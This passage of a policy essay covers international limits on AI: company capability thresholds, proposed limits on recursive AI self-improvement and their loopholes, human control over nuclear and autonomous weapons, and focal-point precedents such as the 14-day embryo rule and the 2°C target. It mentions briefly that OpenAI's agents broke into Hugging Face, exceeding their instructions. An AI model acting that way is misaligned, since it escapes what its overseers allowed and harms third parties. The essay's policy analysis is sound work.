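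OpenAI did not necessarily break its rule, which allowed development to continue once the safeguards were in place. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided which safeguards were good enough. The threshold may still have influenced what the company did. According to OpenAI's "Path to Astra", the company paused some training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, although the July hacking incident also gave it a reason to slow down.

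Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reported that the model had reached the lower of two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one, which concerns novel weapons. The card also said that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Another evaluator might have interpreted the same evidence differently. In February Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles a stag hunt, in which a player who expects the others not to cooperate has reason not to cooperate either.

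Both companies may have judged their models honestly, but a rival government cannot tell from outside whether a judgment was careful or merely convenient. It also cannot rely on a threshold that a company is free to rewrite. The experts in London strongly favoured compulsory testing by outsiders before release. They also discussed a system in which governments license private firms to certify models, and a developer that fails certification can lose its own licence to operate. However, certifiers will have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. If each government licenses its own certifiers, the United States and China will again have to compare results from two separate groups of evaluators.

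### Recursive self-improvement

In September 2026, a year after the Global Call, the two groups that run it joined a third in asking governments to limit recursive self-improvement (AI Safety Connect, *Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026). This limit could work earlier than limits on other dangerous abilities, because a system that improves itself might gain those abilities before anyone had tested for them. Relatively few companies could break it, since frontier research still takes a lot of computing power.

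The companies' own measures suggest that they have partly automated AI research. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. It also estimated that Claude led under 1% of its AI research and development work in February and 26% in August, though its own models made the ratings. In September OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

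These figures measure different things, and none has an obvious stopping point between zero and 100%. The experts in London similarly objected that any threshold for self-improvement would be arbitrary and contentious, because the process is gradual and has already begun. OpenAI's 2025 framework set its Critical level for self-improvement at either a superhuman research agent or several months of development at five times the 2024 pace, with each new generation of models taking, for example, four weeks. The second test is easier to measure but comes late. If the company had to keep up that pace for four months before anyone declared the threshold crossed, it would already have built about four new generations.

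A treaty could forbid AI systems to develop other AI systems without any human involvement, which would give inspectors a yes-or-no question to answer. But a developer could comply while leaving very little for people to do. Suppose building the next model takes 100 days of research. If AI systems learn to do 90 days of that work almost instantly and humans do the rest, research goes ten times as fast. If humans do only one day of the work, it goes 100 times as fast. Both cases would be legal, although the second might give governments no time to react.

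Requiring human approval for each step has a similar weakness, because a tired employee can approve changes without understanding them. The London experts expected companies and governments to claim that superficial oversight was enough, and to cite the race with China as the reason. A ban on any use of AI in AI research would set the limit at exactly zero, but it would outlaw tools that most programmers at these companies now use every day.

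Another candidate raised in London is a ban on models that update their own weights while running. Engineers can tell fairly clearly whether a system does this. On its own, the ban would be incomplete, since an AI system could train a successor without changing its own weights. It would also prohibit some harmless software, such as spam filters that keep learning from new messages. The Beijing statement also covers successors, but it permits them if humans approve and assist, so governments would still have to decide how much assistance is enough.

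### Lewis's objection about biological weapons

A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons looks like the easiest limit to start with, since nearly every government has already renounced these weapons. Dario Amodei asked for agreements to ban this use at the Security Council in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Three weeks earlier, the analyst James Lewis had dismissed such proposals as out of touch with reality in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026).

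Lewis thinks an agreement requires leaders who share a fear and want to act on it, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban missile crisis. He saw little sign of this in Moscow or Beijing. He also warned that China might negotiate in order to slow the United States down. In talks on conventional arms, by his account, China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons and not its own. A delegation negotiating a capability threshold could do something similar by pressing for tests on which the other country's models score highest.

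Lewis also objects that the same knowledge and equipment serve both medicine and war. Earlier negotiators considered restricting breweries, whose tanks can also grow dangerous microbes. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after wrongly concluding, from satellite images and soil samples, that it was making weapons. AI has the same problem. Shortly before Lewis wrote, American researchers used AI to design viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*, and a ban on models that can design viruses would also stop that work.

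Lewis adds that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. That may reassure governments about one another, but less so about a small group that doesn't mind dying. He also understates how often people have used such weapons. Japan spread plague in Chinese cities during the Second World War, and anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001. His doubts about China look somewhat too strong after the talks that autumn, although neither government has reported any discussion of biological weapons.

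He would rather build on existing agreements, above all the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and several of the London experts agreed. The convention already forbids its parties to develop biological weapons by any means, including with AI, and obliges them to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. A separate ban on using AI for this purpose would add little. Governments could achieve more by agreeing on what a developer must do before it releases a model that might help an amateur, such as testing it in a specified way or restricting who may use it. They would also need a way to check one another's compliance, because the convention still has no inspectorate.

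## Human control over weapons

Unlike a limit on what an AI system can do, a rule that a human must make a particular decision does not depend on testing the system, because it restricts how an army uses the system, however capable it is. Governments have discussed two such rules in nearly the same words, one for nuclear weapons and one for autonomous weapons. The United States and China have affirmed that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks about human control over autonomous weapons began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty.

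### The decision to use nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru on November 16, 2024, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France, Britain and the United States had made a similar but wider promise in 2022, which covered "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, not only the decision itself.

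Xi had to be persuaded. In May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match the earlier promise, and two months later The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) argued that the idea had never appealed to China as a negotiating point. Once Xi was willing, the two governments needed only one sentence to state their agreement.

One reason is that the sentence described what both countries already did. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2022) pointed out that nuclear command systems in both countries still required a human decision, while some defensive weapons on warships did not. Even the Soviet Union, which built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if a surprise attack killed its leaders, reportedly rejected a fully automatic version and left the last step to officers in a bunker.

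A leader also gives up little by making the promise. Handing the decision to a machine would risk a war that nobody in the government had chosen, so a leader normally has reason to retain control of the decision whatever the rival does. If so, the two governments are in neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma, and each can keep the promise without trusting the other.

Negotiators also had few details to bargain over, because whether a human decided to use nuclear weapons is a yes-or-no question that does not depend on the number or size of the weapons fired. The promise builds on the older taboo against using nuclear weapons at all. Supporters of the promise can point to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

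Even so, the line is unclear in one case, where a president orders in advance that missiles launch automatically if sensors detect an attack. A human would have made that decision, perhaps years earlier, so the government could claim to have kept its word.

### What the nuclear promise leaves out

Neither government can check whether the other is keeping the promise. The same computers could recommend a launch or order one, and no nuclear power is likely to let a rival's inspectors examine them. The lack of verification may matter little as long as each leader wants to keep control anyway. It would matter more if a government feared that a first strike could kill its leaders before they could respond, because automating the launch decision would then seem to protect it.

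The promise also does not cover AI that shapes what the human knows. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, Guerra (2025) warns of shorter decision times and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. She calls a legal requirement for human oversight "essential but insufficient". In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) warns that false or corrupted data could mislead the systems that advise on a launch.

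Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm a year. If officers reject 90% of false alarms, they accept one every ten years on average. If they come to trust the system and reject only half, they accept one every two years, even though humans make all the decisions in both cases.

A total ban on AI in nuclear command would close this gap, but Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks one is unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue*. He would rather see Britain, France and Russia join the existing promise, and China and the United States work out more detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks.

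The UN General Assembly tried to widen the promise in December 2025. In the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it demanded human control and oversight over nuclear "command, control and communications systems", which include far more than the launch decision. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies stating that AI will not start a nuclear attack by itself. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed it or abstained. China abstained, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it, although all three had promised human control.

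Their votes do not show that they had changed their minds, because the resolution asked them to disclose more about their nuclear doctrines and called the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which nuclear powers tend to resist. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) likewise attributes the resolution's limits partly to the divide between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states. India, which has nuclear weapons, told the Conference on Disarmament in 2026 that human judgment must remain central to nuclear decisions (Ballawar, *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, 2026). At a meeting in early December 2026, 75 members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their arsenals under human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ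 నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting would extend human control beyond nuclear weapons, but it is less clear. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". An army that let its drones choose which trucks to hit would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

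### The talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone activates it. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone that a pilot steers by radio is not autonomous in this sense. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

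The UN investigator Christof Heyns raised the issue of human control over weapons in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. The following year, governments began discussing it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

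At a review conference in December 2021, a majority of the 125 members wanted curbs on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia opposed them, and the meeting ended with a vague statement about considering possible measures, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*.

In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. They had also agreed on elements that new rules might contain, but not on whether the rules should be binding. Before the next review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations.

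Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the participation of observers such as the European Union and civil society groups, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The dispute took up much of the week, and delegates reached a compromise only after negotiating through the final night. The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The group must work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can still block a treaty in 2028.

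UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to reach a binding agreement by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

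### "Meaningful human control"

Much of the debate has used the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The phrase spread quickly, partly because few people want to defend the alternative, and partly because it left governments free to disagree about what it required. A government that wanted a soldier to approve every strike could support it, and so could one that thought a commander need only choose the area and the type of target.

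The leading military powers have used definitions that suit their own plans. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate. In 2018 China said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But one of its defining features for such weapons was that nobody could stop them once they had started, so a weapon with an off switch might not be covered by the ban.

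Treaty drafters cannot leave "human control" undefined. Many drones in Ukraine have software that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers that distance in 18 seconds. A pilot has usually picked the target beforehand, so one government could say that a human controlled the attack. Another could object that nobody was able to call it off if a child walked into view. If the software takes over ten kilometres away instead, the drone flies alone for six minutes and the claim of human control is weaker, but no distance in between is an obvious limit.

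Speed causes similar trouble even when a human approves every target. The American military struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war there, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that draws on the Guardian. One officer approving 1,000 targets over 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten officers sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes for each. A treaty requiring "meaningful" control would not settle whether 86 seconds was enough.

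Governments cannot agree on whether anyone has crossed the line into full autonomy. Campaigners in Geneva argued that killer robots were already in use. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that, according to experts, there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. Both claims could be true of the same drone if the two groups drew the line at different degrees of autonomy. Even with an agreed definition, inspectors would have trouble enforcing it, because a software update can remove a drone's need for human permission to attack.

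### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

The ICRC and many governments favor a two-tier approach, in which a treaty would forbid some autonomous weapons and restrict how armies use the others. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects a user cannot adequately predict, and weapons that target people. It would allow others, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles, but limit what they may attack and where and for how long they may operate.

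This approach draws a categorical line where the moral objection is greatest and restricts armies less elsewhere. A navy could keep the automatic guns that protect its ships from missiles, because missiles move too fast for a human to approve each shot. The chairman of the Geneva conference, Julien Thöni, said the new mandate would help governments sort weapons into the two groups, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

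A ban on unpredictable weapons would be less clear than a ban on weapons that target people. Predictability is a matter of degree, so governments would need a test and a pass mark, as they would for any dangerous ability. Whether a weapon targets people is closer to a yes-or-no question, but a government could say that its drone was attacking a truck and not the driver. It could also design a drone to hunt vehicles and later load software that recognises soldiers. The limits for permitted weapons would need numbers too, such as how many hours a drone may search and over how large an area.

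### Why the main military powers object

Russia and some other governments consider existing humanitarian law sufficient. It already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapons they use. Supporters of a treaty reply that these rules require judgments about context that machines may be unable to make, and that nobody may be accountable when a machine gets them wrong.

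The United States proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines. American officials have long argued that autonomous functions could make strikes more accurate and so spare civilians. They have also opposed international control of the technology more broadly. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, arguing that it could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The first UN meeting on military AI still took place, in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare, 2026).

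Israel also opposed a binding treaty. China abstained in October 2026 on a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, then in November was among the countries that supported a new protocol or said they were open to one, according to Antena 3. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde describes China's position as a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Reports conflict about France and Germany. Antena 3 lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, while IBTimes UK, citing NPR, lists them among at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules.

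The table gives the results of five UN votes, including those reported in the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The First Committee is the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where every member state has a vote.

| Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Nuclear-armed states against |
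|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | India, Russia |
| Military AI | First Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea, Russia |
| Military AI | General Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command | General Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
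| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Support for action on autonomous weapons barely changed between 2023 and 2026, although the 2023 resolution mainly asked the secretary-general for a report and the 2026 resolution called for negotiations. But most of the governments that voted for these resolutions have few advanced autonomous weapons to give up.

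A summit in Spain in February 2026, the third in a series on responsible military use of AI, had a similar outcome. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, Asia Financial reported. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The declaration set out 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing.

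About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest "blueprint for action" at the previous summit in Seoul in 2024. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even ones that were not legally binding. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because each wanted responsible limits but did not want to limit itself more than its adversaries. A faster weapon is useful to an army whether or not its enemy has one. Nuclear launch decisions are very different, because a leader has reason to keep them in human hands even if a rival does not.

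### The proposals by Sisson and Jiang

In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed ways to build on the nuclear promise. Both are members of an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese experts that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes the danger that concerns them. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the country that owned the network might have minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. The system might instead have malfunctioned or exceeded its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

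Sisson proposes that only humans be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang proposes that AI must never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare.

These lines are categorical, but a country under attack would have trouble telling whether its rival had crossed them, because it can detect an intrusion into its network but not whether a human ordered it. Under a ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command systems, it would not matter whether a human gave the order, though investigators would still have to identify the attacker. Such a ban would also require countries to give up more, because a military might want the option of disabling an enemy's weapons in a war.

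Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government can quickly tell the other that an operation was unauthorised. Such a hotline might not be reliable, because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the existing one about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. The China scholar Carla Freeman says Chinese officers wait for instructions from the top leadership before talking to the United States, which can take days.

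Jiang also wants the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use identical words to justify different degrees of autonomy. This goes further than the dialogue did in February 2024, when its members discussed six terms for a glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems". Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* says they compared their definitions but did not seek shared ones. Neither government has endorsed the new proposals. In May, CNAS (2026) suggested the smaller step of having Trump reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons and let experts from both governments discuss AI in nuclear operations.

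### Whether clarity or low cost explains the difference

The United States and China may have agreed on human control of nuclear weapons because the line was clear, or because neither was giving anything up. Comparing that agreement with a possible treaty on autonomous weapons does not show which explanation is right, because the nuclear promise was clearer and also required them to give up less. Other agreements provide a little more evidence. The judgments in this table of how clear each line was and how much countries gave up are rough.

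| Line | Clear? | Cost to the main military powers | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on blinding laser weapons (1995) | Yes | Low | Both joined |
| Ban on anti-personnel mines (1997) | Yes | High | Neither joined |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI (2024) | No | Low | Only the United States endorsed it |
| Human control over nuclear use (2024) | Mostly | Low | Both affirmed it |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Disputed | High | The United States opposes binding rules, and China is ambiguous |

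The ban on mines is the most useful comparison because it draws a clear line but takes away a weapon that some armies rely on. More than 160 countries accepted it, while the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Five members that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) decided in 2025 to leave because the war in Ukraine had made mines look more valuable to them, even though the line was as clear as before. The Seoul blueprint suggests that a major power can be willing to sign a vague text if it requires little.

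The strongest military powers seem to have been influenced more by what they would lose under a restriction than by how clear it was. Clarity may still have mattered to the many smaller countries that joined the mine ban, since it let each of them know what the others had accepted. The two influences are also hard to separate, because a government that would lose from a clear rule has a reason to keep it vague. China's narrow definition of an autonomous weapon and the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate" human judgment both leave room for weapons that those governments want to build.

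If agreement depends this much on how little states must give up, the nuclear promise is weak evidence that Washington and Beijing would accept a limit on training compute or a halt, since either would require them to give up a great deal. For the same reason, delay probably made a treaty on autonomous weapons harder to reach. When the talks began in 2014, a ban would mostly have covered weapons that armies did not yet have. By 2026 armies were using partly autonomous weapons in several wars, and a ban would have required some to give up weapons they relied on.

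## How a line comes to be the one everyone expects

Delay hurt the talks on autonomous weapons, but time can also help establish a limit if somebody proposes it early and people get used to it before it restricts them. The people in Schelling's puzzles mostly relied on existing features as focal points, such as the only river on a map, but people can also create one. Schelling imagined a department store that puts up signs showing where customers who lose each other should meet. Each customer would follow the signs because the other could read them too.

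### What a law does besides threaten

In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000), the legal scholar Richard McAdams argued that a law can work like those signs. If a country has no custom about which side of the road to use, the government can announce "Drive on the right" without threatening anyone, and drivers will keep right because they now expect others to.

Most laws settle disputes in which somebody loses, so McAdams had to show that the idea applied to them too. He borrowed another of Schelling's examples, in which the traffic lights fail at a busy junction and a bystander starts directing the cars. Every driver would like to go first, but a crash is worse than waiting. A driver signalled to stop has good reason to do so, even if the bystander has no authority or power to punish, because the driver on the other road has seen the same signal and will probably go.

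Game theorists call this kind of dispute a hawk-dove game. Each player can insist or give way. Insisting is best if the other gives way, but if both insist, both get their worst result. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* (McAdams and Nadler, 2008) points out that even a prisoner's dilemma contains a problem of this sort if the players meet repeatedly. People who fish in the same bay might all want to prevent overfishing, which they could do by limiting the number of licences, the size of each catch or the days at sea. They have to choose one of these limits before anyone can tell who is cheating.

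### A spinner and a leader

McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, had 95 students play a hawk-dove game for money. If one player insisted and the other gave way, the one who insisted got $2 and the other got nothing. If both gave way, each got $1, and if both insisted, each lost $1. The students played about nine rounds, each against a new opponent.

In some sessions, the experimenter spun a spinner in front of everyone before each round. It pointed to one of the two outcomes in which one player insists and the other gives way. In other sessions, a student acting as leader wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. The experimenters chose some leaders by lot and others by their scores in a quiz about a recent election, and secretly told all of them what to write. The players knew they could ignore the recommendation.

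| Source of the message | Choices that matched it |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Leader chosen by lot | 74% |
| Leader chosen by quiz score | 76% |

(The first row shows how often players happened to make the choice that a message would have recommended.) The spinner produced a rise of 14 percentage points, more than half of the 25-point rise produced by the best-qualified leader, the quiz winner. The spinner's effect was significantly different, statistically, from the quiz winner's but not from the randomly chosen leader's. Afterwards, players rated opponents who had followed the message as fairer than those who had not, although in some sessions the message came from the spinner.

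These messages helped, but much of the conflict remained. If both players independently followed the message 76% of the time, they would reach the recommended outcome in 58% of rounds and both insist in 18%. Without a message, they would both insist in about 25%.

McAdams and Nadler's 2008 experiments applied real legal rules to imaginary disputes. In one, 361 people read that they and a stranger had each acquired the same cat in good faith. In the other, 92 law students were negotiating the last term of a contract. Some participants learned that the law favoured the other side, but that nobody would enforce it or that the parties could agree on something else. Each dispute had two versions, one in which the parties needed to coordinate and one in which they faced a prisoner's dilemma.

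| Dispute | Type of game | Insisted, no legal rule | Insisted, rule favoured the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Hawk-dove | 44% | 27% |
| Cat | Prisoner's dilemma | 66% | 64% |
| Contract | Coordination with opposed preferences | 72% | 42% |
| Contract | Prisoner's dilemma | 90% | 78% |

The rule had a statistically significant effect only where the players needed to coordinate. But in the cat experiment, the difference between its effects in the two games could have been due to chance. The contract game resembles the choice between a cap on training compute and a ban on AI systems that do AI research, because each side prefers a different agreement but would rather have either than none. The prisoner's dilemma resembles the situation of a government that would rush whatever its rival did. A declared line should influence a government in the first situation much more than one in the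 second.

About a quarter of the participants in the cat experiment said they chose what they thought they deserved, and the legal rule made practically no difference to them, even though they needed to coordinate. A government that regards a line as unjust may likewise ignore it. Nadler (2017) later argued that group identity also affects how people respond to law. Unlike a spinner's result, a proposed limit comes from a particular government, and Chinese officials will notice if it comes from Washington.

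### Legal claims in territorial disputes

Paul Huth, Sarah Croco and Benjamin Appel looked for this effect among states by comparing governments' legal claims in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2000. They found that governments were more likely to settle peacefully when the law was clear and favoured one side. Their explanation is that a strong legal claim gives both governments the same idea of how the dispute should end. Similarly, Tom Ginsburg and McAdams, cited by McAdams and Nadler, found that states were most likely to obey the International Court of Justice in disputes that required coordination.

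The same pattern could have other causes. A leader who gives up land can tell voters that the law required it, which may be useful even if the law did not change what the other government expected. A state with a poor legal claim may also want the land less. In any case, the law helped when it clearly supported one outcome, and international law does not yet support one limit on AI over another. Somebody would first have to create the precedent, as a British committee did for research on embryos.

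### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1982, four years after the first IVF baby was born, the British government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on fertility treatment and embryo research. An embryo develops continuously, so the committee could have set a limit at many different points. In 1984 it recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Around day 14, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking the future axis of the body, and soon afterwards the embryo can no longer split into twins. An American advisory board had suggested the same limit in 1979.

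Other stages, such as the beginnings of the nervous system about a week later, would also have been defensible. Warnock later argued that having a definite limit mattered more than the exact number, and that everybody can count to 14. A laboratory can also count days in whole numbers and record them without error, so two inspectors who examine the same records will agree on whether it has broken the rule. They could not be as certain about an estimate of civilian deaths or of an AI model's abilities.

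The limit remained disputed after the committee endorsed it. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all research on embryos. In 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped such research, but the bill ran out of parliamentary time. Five years later, MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days. At least a dozen countries eventually put the limit into laws or official guidelines, including Australia, Canada, China, Japan and Spain. Germany and some other countries banned the research altogether.

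For about three decades the limit hardly restricted scientists, because they could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and stopped there to respect the limit. In the same month, three bioethicists writing in the journal *Nature* called for a review of the rule.

Support for the limit has weakened since. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited work. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator proposed the same number in 2024. Scientists want to study the third and fourth weeks because some miscarriages and birth defects begin then, and because they can rarely obtain embryos of that age without growing them in the laboratory.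 Even the two bodies that wanted to move the line looked for another that would be easy to recognise, and chose exactly double the existing limit rather than 17 or 20 days.

Scientists have also found a way round the rule. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel used stem cells, without egg or sperm, to build structures that closely resemble a 14-day embryo. Many countries wrote their laws for fertilised eggs, and it is unclear whether those laws cover these structures.

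The limit held when scientists first became able to break it, but complying was fairly easy. A British scientist who broke it would have committed a crime, and the two teams in 2016 gave up a few days of data rather than a lead over a military rival. It also seems to have helped that a generation of embryologists had trained under the limit before anyone could break it.

### The 2°C climate target

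The economist William Nordhaus suggested in the 1970s that warming of more than two or three degrees would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. He called his method of setting a standard deeply unsatisfactory. In 1990 a report from the Stockholm Environment Institute described 2°C as a level beyond which the risk of serious damage would rise quickly. Five years later a council advising the German government reached the same figure by adding half a degree to the temperature of the warmest period in the recent geological record.

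Governments then repeated the number in one text after another. European Union environment ministers adopted it in 1996. The G8 group of large economies recognised it in July 2009, as did the Copenhagen Accord that December. In 2010 nearly all the world's governments accepted it at a UN conference in Cancún. By then 2°C had the reputation of a scientific finding, although the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body, had never recommended it.

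David Victor and Charles Kennel argued in 2014 that governments should drop the 2°C target because it was practically out of reach and let politicians look active while doing little. They preferred to track several measures, such as the heat content of the oceans. Two years later, Reto Knutti and colleagues pointed out that no scientific assessment had shown 2°C to be safe. Governments kept temperature targets despite these criticisms, perhaps because one number is easier to rally around than a list of measures.

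A lower limit, 1.5°C, did gain ground. Small island states, which rising seas could make uninhabitable, had been campaigning for it since before Copenhagen. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to stay well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. They also asked the IPCC to study the lower figure. Its 2018 report described how much worse the damage would be at 2°C, and campaigners, companies and governments increasingly treated 1.5°C as the limit. Like the proposals for 28 days, this shows that another simple number with determined supporters can replace an established focal point.

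The world is not on track to meet the target. The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than pre-industrial times, although the Paris goal refers to a longer average. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected warming of 2.3 to 2.5°C this century even if governments kept all their current pledges, down from the 3 to 3.5°C it expected when they signed the Paris Agreement. The falling price of solar panels contributed to this improvement, and the targets may have too.

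The 14-day rule limits how long each laboratory may keep an embryo, so a laboratory that keeps one until day 15 has broken it. A temperature target doesn't specify how much each country must do. Governments could therefore agree to a stricter target without knowing what they would have to give up, and if the world warms by 2.4°C, each can blame the others. A treaty to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below 1% would have the same problem. Governments might easily agree on the figure and still have no way to tell who was breaking the treaty.

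### How this could work for AI

Both numbers started as somebody's proposal and gained the support of a body that governments trusted. Officials then copied them from text to text when doing so had few consequences, and the hard choices came later. Parts of this process are under way for AI.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and told it to write reports that inform policy without prescribing it. Such a panel can tell all governments at once how large a danger is, but unlike Warnock's committee, it is not supposed to propose a limit. Politicians or campaigners would have to do that, as they did for 2°C.

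Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr (2023), in *Social Norms and Social Change*, offer a reason to publish such assessments instead of briefing governments one by one. In their model, people want to do what they think is right and also to act as others do. Everybody knows how people behaved in the past, so the past serves as a focal point and behaviour changes more slowly than opinion. Suppose that the right level of caution rises by one unit, and that people's private information persuades them, on average, of a fraction *β* of the rise. If they give a weight *α* to conformity, their behaviour moves by only

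*β*(1 − *α*) / (1 − *αβ*).

When *β* is 0.8 and *α* is 0.5, people's beliefs move by 80% of the change, but their actions move by 67%. If *α* is 0.8, their actions move by only 44%. Public information narrows the gap between belief and action because everyone knows that the others have received it too. However, the model describes a large population and leaves out the reasons two rival powers have to deceive each other.

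Summit declarations and laws can make a line expected by repeating it. Declarations have so far mostly repeated general principles, which do not single out any line. Laws have been more specific, since California and New York copied the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP from a federal order. Unilateral pledges can also set a precedent, but only if they last. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, it gave others a reason to expect that similar promises would be dropped once they became hard to keep.

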